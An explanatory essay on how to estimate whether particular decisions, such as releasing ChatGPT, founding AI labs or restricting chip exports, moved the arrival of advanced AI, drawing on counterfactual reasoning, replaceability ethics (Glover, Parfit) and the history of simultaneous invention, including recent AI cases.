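# Estimating how much particular decisions shifted AI timelines

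## What does it mean for a decision to move the arrival of advanced AI?

An AI timeline is the date, or the range of likely dates, at which artificial intelligence reaches a stated level of capability. Researchers, investors and governments argue about how particular decisions have changed it. A company may have brought advanced AI closer by founding a lab or launching a product, and a government may have delayed it by restricting chip sales. The question matters most to people who think the world needs time to prepare for very capable systems, because they consider even a month's difference important. Estimates of these effects draw on economics, the history of technology and causal inference, and can range from weeks to years for the same decision.

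A handful of decisions come up often. In 2020 the company OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model about a hundred times larger than its predecessor. In 2021 a group of former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, a rival lab that set out to study AI safety while building leading models. From October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could try for free on the web. In March 2023 it released GPT-4, a much stronger model.

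The claim that releasing ChatGPT brought advanced AI closer, which many people who follow the field would accept, is neither true nor false until someone specifies the decision, the alternative to it, the milestone, and whether to judge by what people could have known in November 2022 or by what happened afterward.

### What the claim has to specify

"Releasing ChatGPT" can mean putting up a free web page, training the model behind it, or OpenAI's whole commitment to large language models. OpenAI was already selling developers access to closely related models, so the web page itself added an easy interface and a great deal of publicity. The broadest definition also includes years of research, which makes the decision's effect larger.

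The alternative to a decision matters just as much. In *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation*, which concerns health policy, the epidemiologist Sander Greenland (2005) describes an effect as a relation between the outcomes of two different actions on the same subject. "The effect of smoking a pack a day" therefore means nothing without a baseline. Smoking a pack a day can cause lung cancer compared with not smoking, but can prevent it compared with smoking two packs. Similarly, OpenAI could have released no chatbot at all, released the same one six months later, or offered it quietly to paying customers. There is no reason to expect the estimated effect of the actual release to be the same compared with each of these alternatives.

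The counterfactual is what would have happened if one decision had been different and everything not caused by that decision had stayed the same. In the ChatGPT counterfactual, Google still has its own language models, Nvidia still brings its next chip to market, and OpenAI still has GPT-4 in testing. Leaving them out makes the release look more important than it was.

A counterfactual is too vague to use unless it specifies an action that somebody could have taken. Greenland imagines a heavy smoker who develops lung cancer at 51 and dies of it at 54, and asks how long he would have lived had he not died of the cancer. He might have lived for decades more if he had never smoked, but if a new drug had cured the tumour, he might have lived only until a heart attack that his smoking had also helped cause. "Suppose the AI boom of 2023 had not happened" is vague in the same way. OpenAI might have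 held its chatbot back, investors might have been short of cash, or the chips might have run out, and each would have had different consequences.

A milestone is a stated level of capability that an observer could recognise when it arrives. "Advanced AI" is too vague to be one. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses several milestones, including Automated Coder (the full automation of coding) and superintelligence (an AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks). The AI Futures Project considers Automated Coder reached when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

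Other milestones come from measurement. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) tracked models' time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, and it was four to six times shorter at 80% success than at 50%. On that trend, a model that completes month-long tasks 80% of the time arrives fourteen to eighteen months after one that completes them 50% of the time. Without a stated success rate, the date of "AI that can do a month's work" is therefore ambiguous by more than a year, and a decision need not move both versions of the milestone by the same amount.

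With a milestone in hand, the quantity of interest is simple to write down:

acceleration = (date of the milestone in the counterfactual) − (date of the milestone in fact)

A positive value means that the decision brought the milestone forward; a negative one is a delay.

An estimate also depends on whether it is made from the standpoint of someone before or after the fact. A before-the-fact estimate is of the acceleration a well-informed person should have expected in November 2022, allowing for the chance that the public would show little interest in ChatGPT. An after-the-fact estimate takes ChatGPT's enormous success as given and measures the difference the release made. One estimate can be many times larger than the other without either being wrong. People easily switch between them, especially when assigning blame, where it matters a good deal whether anyone could have foreseen the result.

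Even in hindsight, nobody can observe when a milestone would have arrived under a different decision, and if the milestone is still ahead, its actual date is unknown too. Using the AI industry of early 2022 as a stand-in for the industry of 2023 without ChatGPT risks what Greenland calls confounding. Spending on AI might have risen between those dates anyway, and this comparison would count the whole rise as an effect of the release.

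### How one lab's decision reaches everyone else

A release can change when a later AI milestone arrives only by changing one of the few inputs to AI progress, because putting a chatbot on a web page does not by itself make the next model more capable.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the inputs to AI progress as a chain. An AI system's capabilities depend on training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it), data, and algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a given level of capability requires less compute. Researchers raise that efficiency by having ideas and testing them on additional chips, and AI systems increasingly help them. Training compute multiplied by efficiency gives effective compute, a common combined measure. Both factors have grown quickly. Training compute for leading language models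 has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a running survey by the research group Epoch AI. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 over seven years.

Money pays for most of what AI development needs, including chips, electricity and salaries. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips, and Cunningham and colleagues think this loop is plainly already at work inside individual AI firms. Attention prompts investment. Investors who had never thought about language models in October 2022 were thinking about them by spring 2023, and so were students choosing a field and executives at rival companies.

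One firm's decision can change the pace for every firm. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) dates the investment boom from ChatGPT's launch and notes that Nvidia's AI-related sales rose more than fourfold in 2023. But by the end of 2025, OpenAI was using only about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute, and the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. If the launch did accelerate AI, much of the effect may therefore have come through companies that had no part in the decision to launch.

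One lab's spending can also reduce the compute available to others, because chips take time to make and supply is limited in the short run. In the same analysis, Epoch AI names Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause of a rise of about 30% in the hourly price of AI chips during 2026. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Spending on that scale partly leads manufacturers to make more chips and partly outbids other labs for existing ones, so an estimate that counts every dollar as adding to the field's compute will be too high.

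### Level shifts, rate shifts and pass-through

On a graph of AI capability over time, progress can be drawn as a rising straight line and the milestone as a horizontal line. The date of arrival is where the lines cross.

A decision might lift the climbing line a little, from today onwards, without changing its slope. The line then reaches the milestone earlier, by the same amount whether the milestone is near or far. This is a level shift, a one-off gain in money, compute or knowledge, after which growth continues at its old rate. A rate shift is a lasting change in how fast money, compute or knowledge grows. It tilts the line, so its effect on the arrival date depends on how far away the milestone is. If progress runs 10% faster for good, a milestone four years away arrives a little over four months early, and one ten years away arrives eleven months early.

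In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord draws the same contrast for the whole human future. He calls a sideways shift of the curve an advancement and a compression of it a speed-up, and treats a delay as a negative advancement. Ord doubts that anyone can advance all of human progress by a full year, since that might take about a year of everybody's work. The same reasoning gives a rough check on large claims about a single field. To bring AI forward by a year, a level shift has to supply about as much progress as the entire field would otherwise have made in that year. That would be hard for a web page to do, though less hard if it brought in many investors.

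Shifts in the rate of progress can be far larger. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that halving compute growth would slow the growth of AI time horizons by 45% to 50%. At that rate, four years of progress would take seven to eight years.

It is often hard to tell whether a decision caused a one-time level shift or a lasting change in the growth rate. On Epoch AI's figures, new AI computing capacity grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A burst followed by slower growth looks like a level shift. But capital spending at the largest cloud companies has risen about 70% a year since GPT-4 came out, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release*. If it would otherwise have risen by 30% a year, the growth rate has increased too. Sales records can't show how fast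 it would have grown without the release.

Ord argues that if a speed-up was bound to happen eventually, whoever sets it off has only brought it forward, which he calls an advancement. Ord thinks farming, which began independently in at least five parts of the world, was such a case. Similarly, if a lab finds a faster way to do research one year before a rival would have, the line is steeper for that year. It then returns to the slope it would have had anyway, but remains higher than it would have been.

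A gain may also fade. Pass-through is the share of an early gain that survives to a later milestone. It is 1 if a product arriving three months early brings the milestone forward by three months, and 0 if the milestone doesn't move. A head start tends to last when progress depends mainly on earlier progress, but if progress is limited by chip factories and power stations that others build on a separate schedule, the leader reaches the bottleneck sooner and then has to wait.

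Cunningham and colleagues provide indirect evidence for some fading. For AI research to keep accelerating without growth in outside inputs, each unit of added capability would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%, and their rough estimate is 9%. Progress therefore still depends heavily on growing supplies of chips and people. However, the calculation leaves out the feedback loop through revenue, and the 9% figure has been rising. Forecasters disagree sharply about pass-through, and some put it above 1 because they expect early gains to compound.

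### An early product is not an early milestone

Arguments about ChatGPT tend to conflate several effects. The most certain is that the public got a capable chatbot sooner. Whether the world will also get Automated Coder sooner depends on the pass-through from one to the other. If the only obstacle were a lack of cheap computing power, an early chatbot would show people the technology sooner without changing the final date. If the obstacle were a few missing ideas, then finding one of them early, or showing the world that an existing one works, could bring forward everything after it. The truth is somewhere in between, and people's views of OpenAI often depend on where they think it is.

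A launch may also draw in competitors, who bring their own money and staff and push incumbents to ship faster. This can shorten the timeline even if the product launched barely earlier than it otherwise would have. When the added competition doesn't change the date of a milestone, it may still affect safety, since six labs in a race may cut corners that two would not.

ChatGPT also got politicians and newspapers talking about the risks of AI, and some people count this in OpenAI's favour. Whether it deserves that credit depends on what would have happened otherwise. If a rival's chatbot had caused the same alarm a year later, with the technology also a year behind, society would have had about the same warning relative to the danger. If the alarm leads to rules that slow development, that delay has to be subtracted from however much the investment sped development up.

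### Averages and intervals

Nobody can observe when advanced AI would have arrived without a particular decision, so estimates of acceleration should be given as ranges. The usual choice is a 90% interval, which leaves a 5% chance that the true value is below the range and a 5% chance that it is above. For example, Epoch AI estimates that about 422,000 of Nvidia's H100-class chips were sold in the last quarter of 2023, with an interval from 356,000 to 501,000. That interval is fairly narrow, but it is for physical goods with sales records. Intervals for acceleration are far wider and may include values on both sides of zero, in which case the estimator can't say whether the decision sped AI up or slowed it down.

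A single average hides even more. Suppose one decision is certain to bring a milestone forward by four weeks. Another has a 96% chance of changing nothing and a 4% chance of setting off a spending race that brings the milestone forward by two years. Both have an average acceleration of about four weeks, but they differ greatly for anyone who thinks two years of preparation could decide how things turn out. The 90% interval is also misleading here, because it runs from zero to zero for the second decision and so makes that decision look like the harmless one.

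## Would someone else have done it anyway?

People accused of speeding up AI often reply that somebody else would have done the same thing. If they are right, the counterfactual looks much like the actual world, and the acceleration is close to zero however dramatic the decision seemed. The reply is about replaceability, the degree to which someone else would have done the same thing, at about the same time, had the actual agent not done it. Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

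1. Another actor was able to do the same thing.
2. That actor was willing to do it.
3. It would have acted at about the same time.
4. It would have acted in about the same way.
5. So the original act made no difference.
6. So whoever did it is not to blame.

In conversation people usually shorten this to "someone else would have", which covers ability and willingness and skips the rest.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, examined the argument using the example of a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did such research, but correctly expects someone else to take the job if he refuses. Glover points out that the same argument would excuse a hired killer or a police torturer, since somebody can always be found to do those jobs, and few of us would accept the excuse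 from them. Yet the argument is hard to refute for anyone who judges acts by their consequences.

### Able and willing

Whether a rival could have done the same thing often depends on what it knew. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked when publishing AI research helps people who want to misuse it. They use the term "counterfactual possession" for cases where a would-be attacker would have acquired the knowledge without the publication, by discovering it, getting it from other attackers or reading another group's paper. The same idea applies to timelines, with rival labs in place of attackers.

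The answer depends on the rival. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that a publication most helps actors in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. If a lab keeps a result secret, its strongest competitor may lose only a few weeks, while a mid-sized company might go without it for years. Considering only the strongest competitor therefore understates how much the publication mattered.

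Later replications can also mislead. In 2019 OpenAI held back the largest versions of GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version to show that replication was easy. It was easy for people who already knew that such a model worked and had read how OpenAI built it, but that is little evidence of whether they, or anyone else, would have built it first.

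A company can have the staff, chips and money for a project and still not think it worth doing. A rival may also become willing only because of the decision in question. If Google hurried out a chatbot in 2023 because of ChatGPT, its launch is poor evidence that it would have launched one that year without ChatGPT.

### When, and in what form

Somebody would have come up with almost any invention eventually, so "someone else would have done it" is compatible with a head start of a week or of twenty years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that if a company had not launched a product, there is a 50% chance that a rival would have launched an equivalent three months later, a 30% chance that it would have taken a year and a 20% chance that it would have taken three years. The average wait is

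0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 12 + 0.2 × 36 = 12.3 months

The company brought the product forward by about a year on average, even though a rival would probably have matched it within a year. More than half of that average comes from the least likely case, in which the rival would have taken longer. Pass-through determines how much of the year carries over to a later milestone.

Having several potential replacements shortens the expected wait for one of them to launch. If one rival would have taken two years on average, and was equally likely to launch in any given month, four such rivals acting independently would have produced a first launch after about six months. But AI companies are not very independent. They share investors, read the same papers, and may all be waiting for the same demonstration that something is possible. The history of simultaneous invention gives some idea of how often a second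 inventor was close behind.

Even if someone else would have taken the same step on the same day, the outcome may have been different. A start-up that launches a chatbot adds a competitor to the industry, while an established company that adds one to its existing products does not. One developer may also spend months testing a model for dangerous behaviour when another would have spent a weekend.

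Some people give this last difference as their reason for taking part. Glover considers a scientist who takes the chemical weapons job intending to do just enough to avoid dismissal, so that the programme makes less progress than it would under a keen replacement. He doubts the plan is as good as it looks, because people find it hard to confine constant deceit to one part of their lives. A founder who would rather run an AI lab than leave the work to someone careless doesn't have to deceive anybody, but can't work slowly either, at least if the plan depends on the lab being among the leaders.

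### Partial replacement

Most cases fall between full replacement and none. A new lab hires people who would mostly have worked at other labs, and raises money that would partly have gone to those labs. Its share of the field's output is therefore a poor measure of how much it added.

Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, compares two rescues, each of a hundred people. In the first, four rescuers are enough and I join as a fifth. My share of the total is twenty lives, but the other four would have saved everyone without me, so I add nothing. In the second, the rescue takes four people and I am the fourth. My share is twenty-five lives, but the other three would have saved nobody without me, so I add a hundred. Parfit concludes that we should compare what happens if a person acts with what happens if they don't, and ignore shares.

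A lab that does a fifth of the world's leading AI research may have added nothing to the total, or far more than a fifth. Suppose a new lab has 200 researchers, 150 of whom came from rivals. The field has gained 50 people if the rivals leave those posts empty, and 200 if they fill them with newcomers, though the newcomers will take time to become as useful. If the lab's success then persuades investors to back two more labs, the field gains more people than the first lab employs. The gain could also be smaller than any of these figures suggest, because researchers spread over more labs may repeat work that other labs keep secret.

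Glover calls this kind of self-reinforcing effect a spiral. For example, when a small party wins more votes, it looks more electable and so wins still more. He adds that we often can't tell where a spiral will begin or how fast it will go. This accounts for much of the uncertainty about the effect of founding a lab. We can count the people it hired fairly easily, but nobody knows how many competitors would have appeared without its example.

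Researchers sometimes offer a different excuse, that their own contribution is too small to matter. Glover answers with an example in which a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch. The next week, the bandits feel guilty about the harm they did, so each takes one bean from each of the hundred plates instead, and no single bandit causes a loss that a villager could notice. Each plate held a hundred beans, so every villager still goes hungry. Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, each act counts as a fraction of it, however small.

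Acceleration is also a matter of degree. If a hundred equally useful papers together bring a milestone forward by a year, and their effects add up, each brings it forward by three or four days. To claim that a paper had no effect, its author would have to show that someone else would have written it, and a small effect is not evidence of that.

### From no difference to no blame

Glover largely accepts that if an act really makes no difference, its consequences give no reason to call it wrong, but he thinks this happens less often than people claim. The scientist in his example could refuse the weapons job and look for useful research instead, while the other candidates might not have cared whether their work was useful. Someone who refuses on principle may also lower the standing of weapons work among colleagues, and can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Glover writes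 that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less".

He concedes that these side effects may not settle the matter for an obscure scientist with a large family and no other job offers. A refusal by Bertrand Russell would have been very different. I think people in a position to found a leading AI lab are much closer to Russell than to the obscure scientist.

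Some people would refuse the job whatever the side effects. Glover calls their position the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's Nobel lecture: let the lie come into the world, but not through me. Glover objects that keeping one's own hands clean may harm other people. He adds that we can admire the character of someone who refuses and still think that refusing was a mistake.

Parfit makes a different argument against the excuse. Two men shoot a victim at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed. Given the other shot, neither made a difference, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither man did wrong. In 1984 Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. To exclude bystanders, he counted only the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently.

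Parfit's example of the two gunmen fits labs that are actually racing. If three labs reach a dangerous milestone on the same day, none of them can excuse itself on the grounds that the other two did the same. The example fits a lone founder less well, because both gunmen fire, whereas the founder's imagined replacement never did anything. For single acts, Parfit reasons much as defenders of replaceability do. He argues that if I save a man's life when someone else would certainly have saved him, I have not benefited the man in the sense that matters morally. By the same reasoning, a lab that escapes blame because a rival would have released the same model can't take credit for the good the model does.

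Parfit later withdrew the appeal to sets of acts. In *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough draft, he argued that only individuals make decisions and deserve blame, and that blame depends on what each person had reason to believe and was trying to do. If neither gunman knew about the other, both attempted murder, and it doesn't matter whose bullet killed the victim. *Overdetermination and Obligation* also rejects Parfit's earlier view and relies on the intentions of the people acting.

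Parfit asks how the two gunmen came to be there if each knew that the other would fire. Suppose they had agreed beforehand that both would shoot. Then each was wrong to agree, because at that stage neither would have gone ahead without the other. Similarly, an AI company may be right in the week of a launch that its rivals will launch regardless, but it may have helped start the race years earlier, when those rivals would not have gone ahead without it.

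The excuse also requires a good deal of confidence about what other people would have done. In *Individual responsibility for carbon emissions*, Barry and Øverland imagine 51 people shovelling waste into a lake until the water rises and drowns a man on an island, though 50 or fewer would have been enough. A sceptic can say that no single shoveller did wrong, and Barry and Øverland find this position powerful and don't try to disprove it. But they suggest that many people resist it because we can rarely be sure that our own contribution makes no difference. A founder has even less evidence than a shoveller, who can at least see the others at work.

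Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers who are deciding whether to publish to ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" rather than whether another group will soon publish the same result. Glover is wary of questions like this, since a country that disarms because it would be good if every country disarmed may be destroyed if it is the only one. The question seems better suited to a conference or a government, which can set rules for many labs, than to a lab acting alone. It doesn't help estimate acceleration, which depends on what other groups would really have done.

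### Did people worried about AI create the leading labs?

People worried about the dangers of advanced AI helped to create DeepMind (founded in London in 2010 and now part of Google), OpenAI (founded in 2015) and Anthropic, as founders, funders or early staff. Some members of the AI safety community have concluded that the people most afraid of the technology made it arrive sooner, and this claim is the hardest test of the reasoning in this section.

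There is decent evidence that organised efforts change what individuals do. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Asya Bergal, 2026) describes a 2023 survey of 329 people working, or likely to work, on catastrophic risks, including employees of AI labs. When asked for the four main influences on their careers, 60% named a programme or organisation that Bergal's employer, the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, was funding. The sample was not random, and some respondents came through the same organisations whose influence the survey was measuring.

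Bergal also quotes the researcher Neel Nanda, who expected to go into finance before contact with this community led him towards AI safety and a job at Anthropic. So not all of the labs' staff came from other labs. But Nanda studies how models work, and adding one person to that field is far from enough to change when advanced AI arrives.

In a 2023 online discussion, community members mentioned estimates of the effect on that date ranging from six months to more than a decade. One participant's own estimate was about five years. The largest figures were mostly ones that participants attributed to each other. When one participant suggested that another believed the effect was a decade or more, that person gave it a probability of about 3%.

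The case for a large effect is that the founders believed in general AI when respectable researchers did not. Their belief made it possible to spend millions of dollars training general models, which would otherwise have seemed like science fiction. The case for a smaller effect is that video games and other industries would have kept making chips cheaper, so more and more people could have afforded to try training large models, until one of them got a good result and convinced investors. The latecomers would then have progressed faster because they would have had better chips from the start.

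One participant reasoned that even if the safety-minded founders had given the field a ten-year head start, the world without them would have reached general AI less than four years after ours, a pass-through below 0.4. The pass-through would be higher if progress had depended more on a long series of ideas than on cheap chips. The disagreement seems to depend mainly on which mattered more, and neither side had much evidence beyond a general impression of how the field had advanced.

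One writer imagines a history of AI without any of these people, in which Google, Microsoft and several Chinese labs develop language models as dull but profitable cloud services, and nobody talks about general AI. Serious investment comes years late, but by 2027 it pays for much better hardware, and progress becomes explosive. Almost nobody has worked on safety by then.

The writer admits that a story is not evidence. The story's ending also depends on some convenient assumptions. For example, ASML, which has a monopoly on the most advanced chipmaking machines, licenses its technology to other firms, removing a bottleneck just in time for the boom. Without that, the imagined world might have stayed years behind. Still, the story is a useful example of replacements who arrive later and take less care.

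Replaceability also changes over time, according to a March 2026 exchange that followed Bergal's article. One participant argued that safety-minded people had done only a small part of all AI research, but a much larger part of the research by people who took general AI seriously, because few others took it seriously. That would explain their large effect on the founding of labs. Now that many researchers take general AI seriously, one more recruit should matter much less.

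Another participant disagreed, arguing that many of the newer believers are following fashion and that the people who think for themselves about where AI is going still do a disproportionate amount to advance it. Both could agree that a founder in 2010 was much harder to replace than one in 2026.

Others in the exchange defended the founders differently. They argued that anyone who blames the community worried about AI for the labs should also credit it for the whole effort to prevent AI catastrophes, and that a slower world without that effort would have faced the same dangers with less understanding of them. This may be a good reason to think the acceleration was worth it, but it doesn't make the acceleration any smaller.

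If other people would have founded similar labs within four years, other people might also have raised a similar alarm about AI in that time. The alarm may have been harder to replace, because powerful AI was always going to be profitable, so money would eventually have attracted other founders, whereas nobody stood to make much from warning about it. But more capable systems would have alarmed people by themselves, and, as with ChatGPT, a delay in the alarm matters less if the technology is delayed too.

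## Does simultaneous invention show that AI advances were inevitable?

On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell reached the patent office with his telephone design a few hours before Elisha Gray arrived with his own. Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* opens with this race and adds the light bulb, the integrated circuit and the jet engine, each of which at least two people invented at about the same time. This is called multiple discovery, in which two or more people or teams independently reach the same result. If it is normal, that supports the argument that another lab would soon have made the same AI advance. But a list of such cases often doesn't show how much later the second inventor would have succeeded if the first had never tried.

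### How researchers counted duplicates

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas used histories of science and technology to list 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently at about the same time. They set no strict limit on the years between duplicates. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its ingredients exist, regardless of who invents it. For example, once boats and steam engines existed, somebody was going to build a steamboat.

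In *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961), the sociologist Robert Merton discussed 264 multiple discoveries that he and his colleague Elinor Barber had studied. Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, 17 had four and 17 had five or more. Merton thought that discoveries made only once, which he called singletons, were the ones that needed explaining. He suspected that most of them would have had a second discoverer if the first hadn't published. The historian John Hedley Brooke notes that Merton supported his view by arguing that scientists would hardly worry so much about priority if nobody else were close.

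Merton counted two discoveries as duplicates even when they were made many years apart. The discoveries came within a year of each other in only about a fifth of his cases, and were ten or more years apart in about a third.

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton asked how many duplicates luck alone would produce. In *Multiple Discovery and Invention* (1979), he took 579 multiples from the historical record and counted the independent discoverers of each. If many researchers each have a small chance of hitting on an idea, the number who succeed should follow a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare independent events:

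P(k) = μ^k × e^(−μ) / k!

Here k is the number of discoverers and μ is the average number per idea. If μ is 1, then out of 1,000 ideas ready for discovery, about 368 have no discoverer, 368 have one, 184 have two, 61 have three and 15 have four. Merton's counts of 179, 51 and 17 are close to the last three figures, but he also found eleven cases with six or more discoverers, where the formula predicts fewer than one.

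This counts against the idea that discoveries are inevitable. A process that produces 264 multiples by chance also produces more singletons than multiples, and leaves over a third of the available ideas undiscovered for the time being. However, lists of duplicates contain no singletons or missed ideas, so the model's figures for those are guesses based on the rest of the curve.

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, made a much larger count, using more than 40 million journal articles. They treated papers as the same discovery if each independently displaced the same older paper, meaning that later authors cited the new work instead of the old. They agree with Merton on inevitability but find that the number of discoverers has a long tail, which doesn't fit the Poisson model. Some ideas seem to be much riper than others. The test is loose, though, because two papers can displace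 the same older paper without containing the same idea.

In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012), the law professor Mark Lemley examined famous inventions and found that, for almost every one, another team had independently made essentially the same advance at about the same time. The exceptions were often accidental discoveries.

### Why a count is not a probability

Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 cases of simultaneous invention but didn't count the inventions that had only one inventor, so their list can't be turned into a percentage. Lemley's approach avoids that problem, but the famous inventions it covers may have more known duplicates than ordinary ones, because valuable inventions attract competitors and lawsuits over who came first leave plenty of records.

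The count also depends on what "the same invention" means. *Progression of the Inevitable*, by Kevin Kelly, cites a history that lists 23 inventors of the incandescent bulb before Thomas Edison. Many of their lamps burned out quickly or needed too much current to light a city cheaply. Edison was decades late if the invention is a glowing filament inside a glass bulb, but he had far fewer rivals if it is a lamp that a power company can build a business on. Similarly, many people had built programs that could hold a conversation before ChatGPT, but almost none had attracted investors.

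Independence is also hard to check, because a later team may already know that the idea works, as the students who rebuilt GPT-2 did. A team that gives up after losing a race usually leaves no record, so historians miss some near-duplicates.

Kelly points out that proving inevitability would require running history again, more than once, and getting the same result each time.

### The gap between duplicates

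For AI timelines, the important quantity is how long the world would have waited for the second discoverer. Suppose that n equally good teams work independently, that each is as likely to succeed in one month as in any other, and that their combined rate of success is r per year. The first success then takes 1/r years on average. Removing one team lowers the rate to r(1 − 1/n), so the average delay is

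1/(r(1 − 1/n)) − 1/r

With r = 1 and n = 4, this comes to four months. It would be a year with two teams and about six weeks with ten.

Those four months are the expected delay from removing a team before anybody knows who will win. Removing the actual winner causes a longer delay, averaging sixteen months, because the model assumes that the other three teams' work so far has brought them no closer. Each team had a one-in-four chance of winning, so the expected delay from removing any one of them in advance is a quarter of sixteen months, or four months. A critic who says the winner sped up the advance by sixteen months and a defender who says four may therefore disagree only about whether to judge the team's effect before or after the winner is known.

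Real teams make progress as they work, which shortens the wait between one team's success and the next. A shared obstacle also shortens it. If all four teams are waiting for the same faster chip, they may succeed within weeks of each other.

Publication distorts the gaps that historians see. In the same example, each discovery would have taken sixteen months longer on average without the winning team. Suppose that the losing teams carry on for six months after the winner publishes and then give up. Only about 31% of the discoveries will have a duplicate, and those duplicates will come less than three months after the original on average. A historian would conclude from this record that most of the discoveries were the work of one team and the rest were very close races.

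Secret discoveries are more informative, because a result that nobody hears about can't discourage or help rivals. *Classics in Historiography of Science* describes Merton's example of Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century scientist who left much of his work unpublished. In the early 1770s, Cavendish measured how the force between electric charges weakens with distance, and Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published the same law in 1785. Cavendish also found the relation between voltage and current in 1781, 46 years before Georg Ohm published it. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out a method of public-key encryption in 1973. Three researchers at MIT found it independently in 1977, twenty years before GCHQ disclosed Cocks's work.

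All three results were "inevitable" in the sense that someone else found them, but the world would have waited between four and 46 years. The AI industry now has far more people working on each problem than any of these fields had, so the wait for someone else to find a result should be shorter.

### Duplicates in AI

Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, calculates how much each connection in a network contributed to an error. Seppo Linnainmaa published the underlying calculation in 1970, and Paul Werbos described a version in his 1974 thesis. Yann LeCun and David Parker each arrived at the method by 1985, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized it in a 1986 paper. Without that paper, progress in the field might have been delayed by a year or two. But the method had already existed for well over a decade with little effect on the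 field, so the date of its first discovery was a poor guide to when it would matter.

The transformer, which Google researchers published in June 2017, relies on attention, a way for a model to weigh each word in a passage against the others. Researchers in Montreal had used attention for translation in 2014. A month before Google's paper, a Facebook team released a translation system that could also process all the words of a sentence at once during training, but it relied mainly on a different technique. Facebook had independently reached the same goal, but with a different design from the one the whole industry later adopted. Google published that design immediately, so nobody can tell how long another team would have taken to find it.

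Scaling laws are formulas that predict how a model's errors fall as its size, data and computing power grow. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu published an early version in December 2017. OpenAI's better-known paper followed in January 2020 and cited Baidu's, so the two were not fully independent. OpenAI treated its results as a reason to spend heavily on GPT-3, while Baidu had made no similar investment in the two years between the papers, so the willingness to invest in scaling was harder to replace than the knowledge behind it.

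In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to reason at length before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed a similar model in November, and in January 2025 DeepSeek and another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, published their methods on the same day. OpenAI had already shown that the approach worked, so this was not a clear case of simultaneous invention. The timing suggests that either Chinese company could have developed the method without the other, but it doesn't indicate when either would have done so without OpenAI.

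The closest recent duplicate is mathematical. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP does not equal VNP. The releases came about four hours apart, according to Zhang Jiaxin (2026) in *Two AI Companies Publish Proofs of "VP ≠ VNP" on the Same Day*. The theorem implies that no efficient procedure built from additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a quantity defined on a square grid of numbers. The problem had been open since the late 1970s, and Lance Fortnow (2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, calls the theorem the year's most important result in computational complexity so far.

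It is unclear how independent the two proofs were. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, thinks the techniques look similar, since both proofs compress the problem and then finish with a classic type of argument called diagonalization. But Anthropic proved a stronger bound, showing that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as an exponential of (log n)^(4/3), where n is the width of the grid, while OpenAI's exponent was 5/4. Zhang also reports differences at key steps. These differences make simple copying unlikely, but neither Aaronson nor Fortnow says whether the companies worked without knowledge of each other's progress. The four-hour gap is also only between the announcements, and OpenAI may have had its proof for weeks and released it because Anthropic had released its own.

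This was the second such coincidence in about a month. In October, models from the same two companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the minimum time any method needs to solve certain logic puzzles. *OpenAI and Anthropic Models Simultaneously Refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (Natalia Samoilova, 2026) reports that they did so independently. If one of the two companies had not existed, the world would probably still have had both results almost as soon.

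The two companies train their models on much of the same text, by similar methods, and then try them on the same famous problems, so they are clearly not the independent teams that the random-arrival formula assumes. Their near-ties are good evidence that they were about level in late 2026, but no evidence that either would have been as far along without years of competition from the other.

AI also lets researchers rerun a discovery, at least roughly, as Kelly's test requires. After an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a claim about points in the plane, an Anthropic researcher gave the problem to the company's Mythos model. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #170* that Mythos solved it too, sometimes with OpenAI's argument and sometimes with a different one. However, the researcher already knew that an AI could solve the problem.

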